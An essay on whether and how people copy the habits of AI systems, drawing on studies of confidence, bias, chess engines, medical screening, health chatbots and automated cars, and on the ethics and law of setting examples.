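A chatbot can say within seconds that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that 7,387 is not a prime number. The two answers look equally easy. Many people can safely give the first from memory, but the second takes work. Someone who tries dividing by each prime in turn won't find one that goes in exactly until the 23rd, which is 83. A person who answers at once will probably say that 7,387 is prime, because it has no obvious factors.

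The speed of a chatbot's answer is a poor guide to how much thought a person should give the same question. The length of its reasoning isn't reliable either, if the model wrote some of it after settling on its answer.

An experienced person can sometimes answer at once because they have seen many similar cases. A beginner who copies the quick answer has neither that experience nor the unstated reasoning behind the answer. Whether people become hastier after using fast chatbots is an open question.

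### Skipping the check

An AI system can work through a problem twice, compare the results and show only the conclusion. A person who sees many such conclusions may come to think a first draft is good enough.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) tested how well people check a polished answer. They asked 200 people to plan four events, including a camping trip and an office recruitment event. For each event, participants could request a GPT-4 plan from which the researchers had removed one important step.

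People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss the important step. They had seen an on-screen warning that AI makes mistakes, and the most complete plan for each event earned a $10 bonus. In a second experiment, the researchers gave advice to a randomly chosen subset of 300 people. Those who received it became more confident in the AI and in their own planning.

Participants could see the advice while they wrote, so these experiments measured reliance more than copying. But they show how easily people can mistake a long, tidy answer for a complete one. Someone who learns from that style may learn to write tidy plans without learning to check for what is missing.

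### Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, consists of factual questions that models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. In early November 2026, the rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

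The most accurate model on the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68 percent of questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it must have answered 22 percent of the questions wrongly. That is about 69 percent of the questions it didn't get right. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, appears to have got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong.

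Not all of these wrong answers were guesses, since a model may have learned a false fact from its training text. But a model that rarely declines to answer will give many answers with little basis. Whether that is harmful depends on what happens next.

Suppose a right answer saves 10 minutes, checking an answer takes 1 minute, and acting on a wrong answer wastes an hour. Saying "I don't know" neither saves nor loses time. A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right saves 2 minutes on average if someone checks it and discards it when it is wrong (0.3 × 10 − 1). If someone acts on the guess without checking it, they lose 39 minutes on average (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 60).

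| What someone answers | Gain if every answer is checked | Gain if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| One guess, 30 percent likely to be right | 2 minutes | −39 minutes |
| 100 questions, with Claude Fable 5.1's results | 590 minutes | −640 minutes |
| 100 questions, with Gemini 4 Carbon's results | 526 minutes | 290 minutes |

Under these assumptions, a guess is worth making if its chance of being right is above 10 percent when somebody will check it, or above 86 percent when nobody will. Fable's readiness to answer is worth more than Carbon's caution when every answer is checked, but much less when nobody checks.

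The costs are invented, and real checks miss some mistakes. But an employee who learns from an assistant to always have an answer for colleagues is probably in the last column. They also remember far fewer facts than either model, so their guesses would be worse.

### Learning a machine's bias

People can absorb a machine's pattern of judgement without seeing its reasoning. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments on this with 1,401 participants.

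In the first experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65 percent of the time. People's answers were inconsistent, so the network could predict them better by exaggerating their slight bias.

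A new group of 50 people did the task alone and then another 300 times with the network. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their first answers were "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time when they worked alone and 56.3 percent with the network. By the last 50 rounds, the figure had reached 61.4 percent. Because they gave these first answers before seeing the network's response to the same faces, they weren't simply deferring to it.

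Other participants saw answers from people instead, and their bias did not reliably change. They switched their answer in 11 percent of disagreements, compared with 33 percent for those working with the network.

The network had more influence partly because its answers were more biased and partly because people knew it was an AI. When the researchers presented the network as a person, participants still became more biased, but less so. Participants also became more biased when the researchers presented human answers as an AI's.

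Another experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85 percent of the pictures it made of financial managers. Participants looked at faces of men and women from three racial groups and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose a white man 32 percent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38 percent afterwards. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

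The pictures were no longer on the screen when participants chose again, so the effect lasted at least a few minutes, but Glickman and Sharot didn't test whether it lasted longer. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports separate experiments, repeated with several groups of adults, in which a biased AI also made people more biased.

In all of these cases the machine was wrong too, so a more accurate machine would have set a better example. Confidence is a harder case, because a machine can be justifiably confident and still set a bad example for someone who knows less.

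### Borrowed confidence

A forecaster is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people take on the confidence of a well-calibrated AI. They showed 270 participants short profiles, with details such as age, occupation and education, and asked whether the person in each profile earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 profiles alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone, and stated their confidence each time.

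The AI was right on 80 percent of its profiles, and its confidence averaged 80.4 percent. Participants working without its help were right 64 percent of the time. If they copied its confidence, they would be overconfident by about 16 percentage points.

The participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it and stayed closer afterward, but their accuracy didn't change. Someone whose confidence rose from 70 percent was now further from their true accuracy, while someone whose confidence fell from 95 percent was closer to it.

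Participants stated their own confidence before seeing the AI's answer to each profile. It made no reliable difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or decided by itself while they watched, so seeing its confidence seems to have been enough to affect theirs.

Some participants learned after each profile whether they had been right, and their confidence moved less. Once the AI was no longer involved, their confidence was not reliably closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. Participants who got no feedback kept most of the change. People who ask a chatbot for advice often don't find out for months, if ever, whether it was good.

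The experiment would have been stronger with a second AI that was, say, 60 percent confident, or with a group that never saw an AI. Without either, we can't rule out that practice alone moved people's confidence towards 80 percent.

People can also learn to correct for an AI's confidence. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants worked with an AI over 50 rounds and learned to judge fairly accurately how often it was right, even when it was overconfident or underconfident. When the AI was more likely to be right the less confident it was, some participants failed to learn. But the experiment measured how people judged the AI, and someone can discount a chatbot's confidence and still pick up its tone.

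*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment with 304 people in which detailed or moderately confident answers moved participants' beliefs towards the AI's. Very definite answers could make them less willing to change their minds. This is evidence about persuasion rather than copying, but it suggests that a measured tone may have more influence than an extremely confident one.

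### An engine's line in a chess opening

Strong chess players prepare their opening moves with an engine. The engine recommends a sequence of moves, called a line, and estimates how good the resulting position is. That estimate assumes both sides continue to play about as well as the engine does.

Suppose an engine can suggest two lines. With perfect play, the sharp line earns 60 percent of the points on average and the quiet one earns 52 percent. The sharp line requires five exact moves in a row, and a player who misses any of them averages only 10 percent. The quiet line still earns 52 percent if the player makes small mistakes.

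The engine should choose the sharp line. But a player who has an 80 percent chance of finding each exact move has only a 33 percent chance of finding all five and can expect about 26 percent of the points. The sharp line is better only for a player who finds each move at least about 97 percent of the time.

Memorising the first three moves raises the player's expected score to 42 percent, which is still worse than the quiet line. Memorising all five raises it to the full 60 percent, as long as the opponent replies as the engine predicted. If the opponent makes an unexpected move, even a slightly inferior one, the player has to continue without the engine in a position that the engine could handle. The engines that Hamade and colleagues built for weaker partners avoided such positions.

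Before a tournament, players can test a line by having the engine play less obvious replies and trying to answer them without help. If they keep making mistakes, the line is too difficult for them, however highly the engine rates it.

The best players can safely play more of these lines. Fortune (2016) reported that Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, was known for playing "ugly" moves like a computer's, which look wrong to most people but work better. A club player who copies one of those moves may not know why it works or what to play next.

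### When machines improve people's judgement

Chess players have also improved by training with machines. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, studied this using a difference in access to chess computers. Players in the West could readily buy them from 1977, while players in the Soviet Union practically could not (INSEAD Knowledge, *How AI can improve human performance*). The computers helped by giving players an opponent when human ones were scarce.

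But the computers didn't make typically human mistakes, so these players didn't learn to exploit them as they would have against human opponents. Moves that are good against a machine aren't always the most useful ones to practise for a game against a person.

*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, 2024) found that the best players' decisions had improved steadily over four decades as computers advanced. The newest engines, which use neural networks, had not yet made a significant difference, but professional Go players improved sharply once similar programs became available. Chess players had already been learning from strong engines for years, so they may have had less to gain.

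Neither chess study looked at opening lines. Researchers could test whether players copy lines they can't handle by comparing, in records of real games, how often players make mistakes just after their preparation runs out in sharp engine lines and in quieter ones.

An accurate machine can improve simple judgements as well. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people watched dots move across a screen and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. Their average error was 15 percentage points when they worked alone and 13.5 with an algorithm that was always correct. They made each estimate before seeing the algorithm's, so they had become slightly better at the task themselves. However, they may have improved simply because the correct answers showed them their mistakes.

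The same people also worked with an algorithm that overestimated the movement to the right, and their estimates shifted the same way. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were about the same size. Someone may correctly feel that a machine has improved their judgement and still not notice what else they have learned from it.

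## Medical advice and clinical habits

Clinicians and patients are likely to copy different things from an AI system. A clinician may drop a step because the system skips it. A patient may apply advice that a chatbot tailored to one person to someone else, or adopt the chatbot's way of ruling out illnesses.

### One reading or two

In some screening programmes, two clinicians read every scan because each misses cases that the other finds. An AI system may be accurate enough to read each scan only once. The following invented figures illustrate what could happen if clinicians copied the AI and gave each scan only one reading.

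Suppose 100 people with a disease have a scan. The system finds 98 of them, and a clinician finds 85 and misses 15. If a second clinician is equally good and makes mistakes independently of the first, the second will miss 15 percent of those 15 cases, or about 2. Two clinicians together therefore do about as well as the system, and dropping the second reading leaves about 13 more people undiagnosed.

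In practice, clinicians' errors aren't independent, because some scans are hard for everyone. Both clinicians can miss a faint tumour behind dense tissue, for example. Suppose 20 of the 100 cases are hard, and each clinician finds 45 percent of those and 95 percent of the rest. Each still finds 85 cases overall, but there are about 6 cases that both miss.

| Who reads the scans | Cases missed out of 100 |
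|---|---|
| The system, once | 2 |
| One clinician | 15 |
| Two clinicians with independent errors | 2 |
| Two clinicians who both struggle with the same 20 scans | 6 |

The second reading then saves 9 people instead of 13. It also takes 10,000 extra readings. If each clinician wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people, and one flag is enough to call someone back, the number called back needlessly rises from 495 to as many as 965. A hospital might reasonably decide that the second reading isn't worth it, but it should base that decision on its clinicians' error rates, not the system's.

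Clinicians would be copying the system if they came to think one reading was enough and dropped the second even where they had no system to help them. A hospital that replaces the second clinician with the system is not copying it, because the system does the reading. Clinicians who dropped the second reading would be slow to notice the harm, because in this example they would miss roughly one extra case in every 800 to 1,100 scans, and a missed tumour may come to light years later at another hospital.

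Whether clinicians do this is an open question. There is better evidence that people can take on a system's way of judging images.

### A bias that outlasted the AI

In Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments, participants played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease called Lindsay Syndrome. Each image showed 2,500 "cells", some dark and some light, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. The researchers randomly chose which colour meant disease for each participant. Everyone had to classify at least five of six practice images correctly before starting.

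Some participants then saw a verdict from an AI, "positive" or "negative", above each image. The AI was fictitious, and the researchers had written its verdicts in advance. It was right about 50 of the 60 images and wrong about the other ten, in which 40 percent of the cells were dark and 60 percent light. In the first experiment, the first ten images included none of the ones the AI got wrong, so that participants would see it give correct verdicts before it made a mistake.

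The first experiment tested only how much people relied on the AI. Among 169 psychology students, those with the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten tricky images, compared with 0.7 for those without it. In the next two experiments, with about 200 people each, the researchers also had participants work without the AI after using it. The table shows how often people misjudged the tricky images and includes a later experiment from 2026.

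| Experiment | With the AI | After using the AI | Without ever having used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, 2023 | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| Third, 2023 | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| Third, 2026 (people who got no warning) | 35% | 24% | 6% |

A little under half of the AI's effect remained after the AI was removed in the second experiment, and most of it remained in the third. Half of the participants in the third experiment worked alone first, but this didn't protect them. They misjudged 7 percent of the tricky images alone and 37 percent with the AI's assistance. About four in five participants in that experiment said they had noticed some of the AI's mistakes, but noticing them wasn't enough either.

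In the third experiment, participants' errors didn't fade as they went on working alone. Vicente and Matute point out that the errors should have faded if participants had simply been slow to start paying attention again after letting the AI do the work. The researchers also included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never judged. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI put an average of 2.9 of these five in the category that the AI had wrongly given to the tricky images, compared with 2.2 for people who hadn't used it. The AI users seem to have learned a slightly different rule for telling sick from healthy.

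The experiments show that people can pick up an AI system's way of judging, but not that they will copy the system when it skips a step that they need and it doesn't.

Vicente and Matute found the effect again in 2026 with new participants and an AI that erred on mostly dark images instead of mostly light ones. The effect was weaker among people who had been warned that AI can make mistakes. After the AI was removed, the warned participants misjudged 15 percent of the tricky images, not reliably more than people who had never used it did. Both papers are by the same two researchers and use nearly the same task, but Glickman and Sharot found something similar when people judged faces alongside a biased network.

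In 2023, the participants who worked alone made almost all their errors on images where the two colours were nearly balanced, and hardly any where the split was 70 to 30 or wider. Two such people would often fail on the same images, so a second opinion would catch fewer mistakes than one might expect. Their errors would overlap even more if both had also learned from the same biased AI.

### From volunteers to doctors

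None of this shows how often doctors would repeat a system's errors. Vicente and Matute designed the task so that prior expertise would make no difference. Their participants had learned the rule a few minutes earlier, were not responsible for any patients, and never found out during the main task whether they were right. A radiologist has years of established habits and sometimes learns from a biopsy that a reading was wrong.

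However, the experiment was also easier than real diagnosis, which should have protected participants. They knew the exact rule and could see everything they needed to apply it. A doctor looking at a faint shadow often has no such rule, and may find it harder to notice that their judgement has shifted.

Expertise doesn't fully protect people from biased AI advice while they are using it. Vicente and Matute describe a study by Adam and colleagues in which biased recommendations about mental health emergencies strongly influenced both experts and non-experts. The closest evidence of what happens to real doctors afterwards is the case study of clinicians who seemed to absorb the criteria of a model that predicted a kidney obstruction in children. It suggests that this can happen to specialists, but one case can't show how common it is.

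### Fewer growths found after AI arrived

A widely reported 2025 study found that doctors did worse without AI after they had begun using it. This would be a loss of skill rather than a case of doctors copying AI.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared only colonoscopies done without it, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the share of these colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

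The software points out growths, so if the doctors had copied it, they would have found more. Instead they found fewer, perhaps because they had become used to leaving part of the search to the software. To establish copying, researchers would have to show that doctors had begun to overlook the same kinds of growth as the software does, and they can't show that with an overall detection rate.

The software may not have caused the drop. The study was not randomized, so the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the heavier workload could also explain the drop.

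A newer trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
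|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors barely changed, which makes a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one. The two studies counted different things, and the Norwegian before-and-after comparison didn't adjust for differences between patients. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, almost none of that gain remained after the AI was removed.

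That last result is also relevant to copying. The inexperienced doctors had each watched the software mark polyps through about 90 colonoscopies. If they had learned to search as it does, they should have kept some of the improvement. But three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest gain. The software also showed them only where a polyp was, not how to look for one.

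### How much accuracy reaches the patient

Many people now consult a chatbot before seeing a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32 percent of US adults had used one for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people assess medical problems with a chatbot's help. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of a medical problem and asked them to imagine having it at home. Participants had to name the conditions it might be and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three chatbots or whatever they normally would, which was mostly an internet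 search.

When the chatbots received the full description directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. In conversations with participants, they named one in 66 to 73 percent of cases. The participants named one in less than 34.5 percent of their final answers, doing worse than a comparison group that had no chatbot. Participants chose the right course of action less than 44.2 percent of the time, about as often as the comparison group.

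Both the participants' messages and the chatbots' replies contributed to errors. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, but only a third of these were correct, and participants were poor at telling which. One participant justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

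The chatbots dated from 2024, and current models have much more medical knowledge. But the 2024 models already got 94.9 percent right when given all the facts, so more knowledge alone would not solve the problem. A newer model might help more by asking better questions.

Developers can't easily find such problems by testing on simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues had another AI play the patient, the simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, and its results for each scenario did not predict how well people would do. Like the weakened chess engines, an AI told to act like an ordinary person made different mistakes from those of real people.

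Medical training seems to help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those who could use a chatbot chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those who couldn't. The students probably knew better than people without medical training which details mattered and which suggestions to believe, though the two trials used different cases.

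Both trials measured reliance, since participants had the chatbot in front of them. Someone who later reuses what the chatbot told them can't give it more details or ask what it meant, so they would probably do even worse.

### Using someone else's advice

Suppose a healthy 25-year-old asks a chatbot about a headache. She says she has slept badly, has no other symptoms and takes no medicines, and the chatbot suggests rest and ibuprofen. She relies on that advice for her own headache. A month later she copies the chatbot by giving the same advice to her 70-year-old father, who has a headache and takes a blood thinner. Ibuprofen could cause him serious bleeding, and a new headache at his age may also need a doctor's attention.

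*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* points out that chatbots can tailor explanations to the details a user gives. This makes the advice more useful to that user, but it can be more dangerous for someone else who copies it. A leaflet in a box of ibuprofen has to list everyone who shouldn't take it. A chatbot told that the user takes no other medicines can leave that list out, and the advice then looks as if it has no exceptions.

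Passing on medical advice can be unsafe even when the symptoms are similar. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, two people sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The second answer was wrong, but a friend following it for "the same headache" would have had no way to know that.

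Second-hand advice may affect what the next chatbot recommends. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* cites earlier findings that reassurance from family or friends can lead a model to recommend less urgent care. If the father tells his own chatbot that his daughter thinks it's nothing, it may recommend less urgent care than he needs.

It's unclear how often people reuse advice in this way. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey of 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Nearly half of the 63 had followed the advice, and about a fifth had checked it elsewhere. Both shares were lower than for search engines, so people did not especially trust chatbots, but few would have caught a mistake before passing it on.

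### Ruling an illness out

People can also copy the way a chatbot decides that something isn't serious. Suppose a chatbot asks a user with a headache about five warning signs of a dangerous illness. The user has none of them, so the chatbot says the illness is unlikely. The user remembers only one of the questions, perhaps about a stiff neck, and from then on treats any headache without a stiff neck as harmless.

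In another invented example, each of the five signs appears in 60 percent of people with the illness, independently of the others. All five are missing in only about 1 percent of cases (0.4 to the fifth power), so the chatbot, which asks about all five, rarely gives false reassurance. Someone who checks for only one sign will miss 40 percent of cases. Real symptoms tend to appear together, so each extra question helps less than this calculation suggests, as with the second reader of a scan, but asking five questions still catches more cases than asking one.

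A chatbot that gives medical advice without asking questions sets a worse example than one that asks first. Doctors normally begin by asking about symptoms and medical history, because patients don't know which details matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis the doctor made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one. People who get used to instant answers may come to expect a diagnosis from a single symptom, and may diagnose their friends the same way.

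Developers can design a chatbot to ask questions first. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) describes a chatbot that prepares people for a doctor's appointment by asking about their situation and helping them list their questions in order of importance. In a trial with 802 US adults, its conversations fitted the patient's health context 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 90.4 percent for a chatbot that used the same model with minimal instructions. Clinicians' assessments and patients' ratings were not significantly correlated, so patients may not be able to tell which chatbot sets the better example.

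Patients could safely copy this chatbot's main habit of writing down symptoms and questions before an appointment, since anyone can do that. The trial didn't test whether patients kept doing it without the chatbot.

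## Whether developers and their systems should take copying into account

A chatbot that asks about five warning signs before ruling out an illness has served its user well. If the user later asks a friend about only one of those signs and wrongly reassures the friend, the chatbot has made no mistake, and the user meant to help. The developer could say that it isn't responsible for what users tell their friends, but it could also have predicted that some users would pass the method on and had the chatbot explain why all five questions matter.

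### What a developer can foresee

We normally expect people to allow for how others are likely to respond to them. A builder who leaves a ladder against a school wall overnight can't escape blame by pointing out that the children chose to climb it. A car company is in a similar position if it knows that drivers tend to leave shorter gaps when they are beside cars that follow closely. Several simulator experiments have found this effect, so the company could foresee it.

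The evidence that copying hurts anyone is much weaker. None of the driving or programming studies traced any real harm to it. A developer that redesigned its product for every imaginable harm would never release anything.

This is a good objection to making expensive changes now, but not to doing more research. The evidence is thin partly because few researchers have looked, and companies often hold the records that would help. How long a developer should wait also depends on what could go wrong. The question of whether programmers use more underscores can wait because the answer doesn't affect anyone's safety. But driving close behind another vehicle can kill people, and the simulator results are already strong enough to justify a proper study on the road.

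### Copiers who choose, and people who don't

A driver who follows too closely is responsible for doing so, whatever the driver in the next lane was doing. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave a reason for this in *Causation in the Law* (1959), arguing that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal link between the first person's act and the harm.

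Chess players who take an opening line from an engine usually meet that standard, because they know where the line came from and can test whether they can handle it. Drivers on a motorway often don't, because they may not know that the next car is automated or notice that their own driving has changed.

Someone who copies an AI system can accept a risk only for themselves, even if they are fully informed. A driver can't accept it for the family in the car ahead, and neither can a programmer for the customers whose data is on a live system. A developer therefore has a stronger reason to prevent harm to these other people than to protect the person copying.

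A company can have a reason to help prevent a crash even if the driver would deserve most of the blame.

### One design, millions of encounters

A person who tailgates sets an example for a few people on each trip, and most of the other drivers those people see behave differently. A software update can change the behaviour of a whole fleet of self-driving cars overnight.

Suppose a fleet of 10,000 automated cars passes a million drivers a day, and one in every ten million of these encounters eventually leads to a crash because people copy the cars. That would cause about 36 crashes a year, or one per car every 274 years on average, so nobody could discover the problem by watching a single car. MacAskill and Davidson argue similarly that modest effects of AI character could become enormous across hundreds of millions of interactions.

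However, a fleet multiplies drawbacks and benefits as well as harms. If a longer gap delays each passenger by a few seconds, those seconds add up too. The number of encounters makes the decision more important, but it doesn't determine whether the gap should be longer.

### What a change gives up

Some changes have almost no downside. For example, a coding agent that runs a risky command in a disposable copy could add a sentence saying so. MacAskill and Davidson argue that companies can make small changes like this despite competition, because a mild annoyance won't make users switch to a competitor's product.

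Other changes have large drawbacks. Suppose automated cars fill a motorway lane at 30 metres a second, each half a second behind the one in front. Allowing 0.15 seconds for the length of each car, about 5,500 cars pass in an hour. Increasing the gap to 1.1 seconds cuts that to about 2,900. But if one car in twenty is automated and the other drivers already leave 1.1 seconds, having the automated cars do the same reduces traffic by only 2 or 3 percent.

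The change therefore has the smallest downside while automated cars are rare, but it may also do the least good then, because drivers have few of them to copy. However, MacAskill and Davidson expect the first AI systems people meet to shape what they regard as normal. If the same is true of driving, early automated cars could influence drivers more than we would expect from so few cars.

A more serious objection is that a system held to human limits may be less safe. If a child runs into the road, an automated car may be able to swerve through a gap that no person could judge in time. The car should swerve, even if a driver who sees it might later try the same thing. Robotaxis already have far fewer crashes than human drivers, and a developer shouldn't give up part of that advantage for a speculative benefit to someone else.

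This objection doesn't apply to every change. An automated car that follows at a longer distance has more time to react, which generally makes its passengers safer, although other drivers may cut in more often. A developer therefore has to ask which of the system's abilities prevent harm and which only save time.

### Protecting adults from bad inferences

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. A company that lengthens its cars' following distance isn't interfering with the driver in the next lane, who is still free to follow closely. If the company's aim is to protect the people in the car ahead, it isn't acting for that driver's good either.

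The charge of paternalism is more convincing when a developer withholds something useful. Suppose a chatbot refuses to suggest ibuprofen to the 25-year-old with a headache because she might pass the advice on to her father. It is then treating her worse because of a mistake she hasn't made. If it instead suggests ibuprofen and tells her who shouldn't take it, she gets the help she asked for and knows when not to repeat the advice.

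Warnings have drawbacks too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, includes unnecessary warnings and caveats among the ways an assistant can let people down. If every answer came with a list of people who shouldn't copy it, users would soon stop reading the lists.

Honesty also limits what a developer can do. People may copy a chatbot's confident tone without having its knowledge. A developer could respond by making the chatbot sound less certain than it is, but Askell and colleagues want Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. A chatbot can still honestly explain why it is confident, for example by saying that it worked out the answer in two different ways.

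### A stunt performer, a surgeon and a professional driver

People who watch a stunt performer ride a motorcycle over a row of buses know from the ramp, the crowd and the protective clothing that the stunt is difficult. A warning is probably enough for adults, though the performer should be more careful in front of children.

An automated car driving half a second behind another gives no sign that this takes special skill. Following that closely looks easy, and any driver can do it as long as the car in front doesn't brake. The car's developer therefore can't use the stunt performer's defence that everyone could see the skill involved.

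A surgeon has a stronger duty to consider the example she sets when students are watching, because they are there to learn from her. Suppose she is experienced enough to skip a check that they will need for years. She should probably do it anyway if it does the patient no harm, but if it would prolong a dangerous operation, she should skip it and tell the students why. She owes the patient the best operation she can perform, and she can teach the students in other ways.

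A coding assistant for beginners is in much the same position as the surgeon. Its developer knows that many users are learning, and the assistant can explain what it does. But the surgeon's students will operate under supervision before they work alone, while a beginner may copy the assistant's habits on a live system the same day.

Professional drivers must obey the same speed limit as everyone else on public roads, however skilled they are. The police can't test each driver's reflexes, and traffic flows more safely when people can predict what others will do. In many countries, ambulance drivers may go through a red light, but they use flashing lights and a siren so that others know the ordinary rules don't apply to them.

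An unmarked automated car that follows other cars closely neither drives as people should nor shows them that it is a special case. Marking it could help, but it could also encourage drivers to pull out closer in front of it, as the Dutch experiment with the "Self-driving" sticker suggests.

### What ethics says about setting an example

The concern that a harmless act can set a harmful example is much older than AI. In his first letter to the Corinthians, Paul discusses Christians who eat food offered to idols. They know that the idols are nothing, so the food does them no harm. But someone who is less sure may see them eating and do the same against their own conscience. Paul writes that if food makes another believer stumble, he will never eat meat again.

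The people Paul describes differ in knowledge rather than reflexes, but the problem is the same because the observer sees the act without seeing what makes it harmless. His answer is so demanding that a surgeon who followed it could never use a technique beyond her weakest student's ability.

In the thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas wrote that people should sometimes hide or postpone a good act that isn't strictly necessary if it would lead the weak astray. He thought they no longer had to hold back once they had explained why the act was right.

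A coding assistant can follow Aquinas's advice by explaining its habits to the person using it. A self-driving car can't explain its driving to the driver in the next lane, and an explanation would do little for someone who copies without noticing.

Immanuel Kant's best-known test resembles the question "What if everyone did that?", but it doesn't settle whether developers and their systems should take copying into account. Kant asked whether you could will everyone to act on the same principle, and a principle can include conditions. Everyone could safely follow the rule "Drive half a second behind the next car only if you can brake within a tenth of a second." An automated car that follows this rule passes Kant's test but still sets a bad example, because other drivers see how closely it follows the next car but don't see the condition.

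### When viewers copied a broadcast

American courts have usually refused to hold broadcasters liable when viewers copied what they saw. In 1979 *The Tonight Show* broadcast a hanging staged with the help of a professional stuntman. The show warned viewers not to try it, but a 13-year-old boy in Rhode Island died after apparently copying the stunt. His parents sued, and in *DeFilippo v. NBC* (1982) the state's supreme court ruled for the broadcaster. It found that the programme had not incited viewers to copy the stunt, and feared that holding NBC liable would lead broadcasters to censor themselves.

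*Walt Disney Productions v. Shannon* (1981) concerned a children's programme that showed how to make the sound of a tyre by spinning a small pellet inside a balloon. An 11-year-old boy tried it with a larger piece of lead and a thinner balloon, which burst and partly blinded him. Georgia's supreme court accepted that the programme could be said to have invited children to do something with a foreseeable risk, but it found no "clear and present danger". An estimated 16 million children had watched, and he was the only one known to have reported an injury.

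A broadcaster can be liable if it encourages people to do something dangerous. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, killing a man inside. California's supreme court upheld a verdict against the station because it should have foreseen that the contest would cause reckless driving, and the teenagers' own recklessness did not excuse it.

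These cases are a poor guide to how courts would treat AI. Courts decided the two television cases on free speech grounds, and a car's following distance isn't speech. Whether a chatbot's words are speech was also unsettled in May 2025. That month, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was speech, and she allowed the suit against the company to proceed.

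Television also differs from AI in morally relevant ways. Viewers know they are watching a programme, whereas people driving near an automated car may see it repeat the same manoeuvre every day without knowing what is driving it. A broadcaster can't change what viewers have already seen, but the car's developer can measure how people respond and update the software, so the developer has more opportunity to prevent harm than NBC or Disney had.

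A ruling that a company isn't liable doesn't mean it acted well. Courts have to worry about how a broad rule would affect free expression, but a developer deciding how its own product should behave can take much smaller risks into account.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* contains several ideas that a developer could apply to copying. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending it the same message and to look for the best response to all of them. They write that its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". They think some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to harm others.

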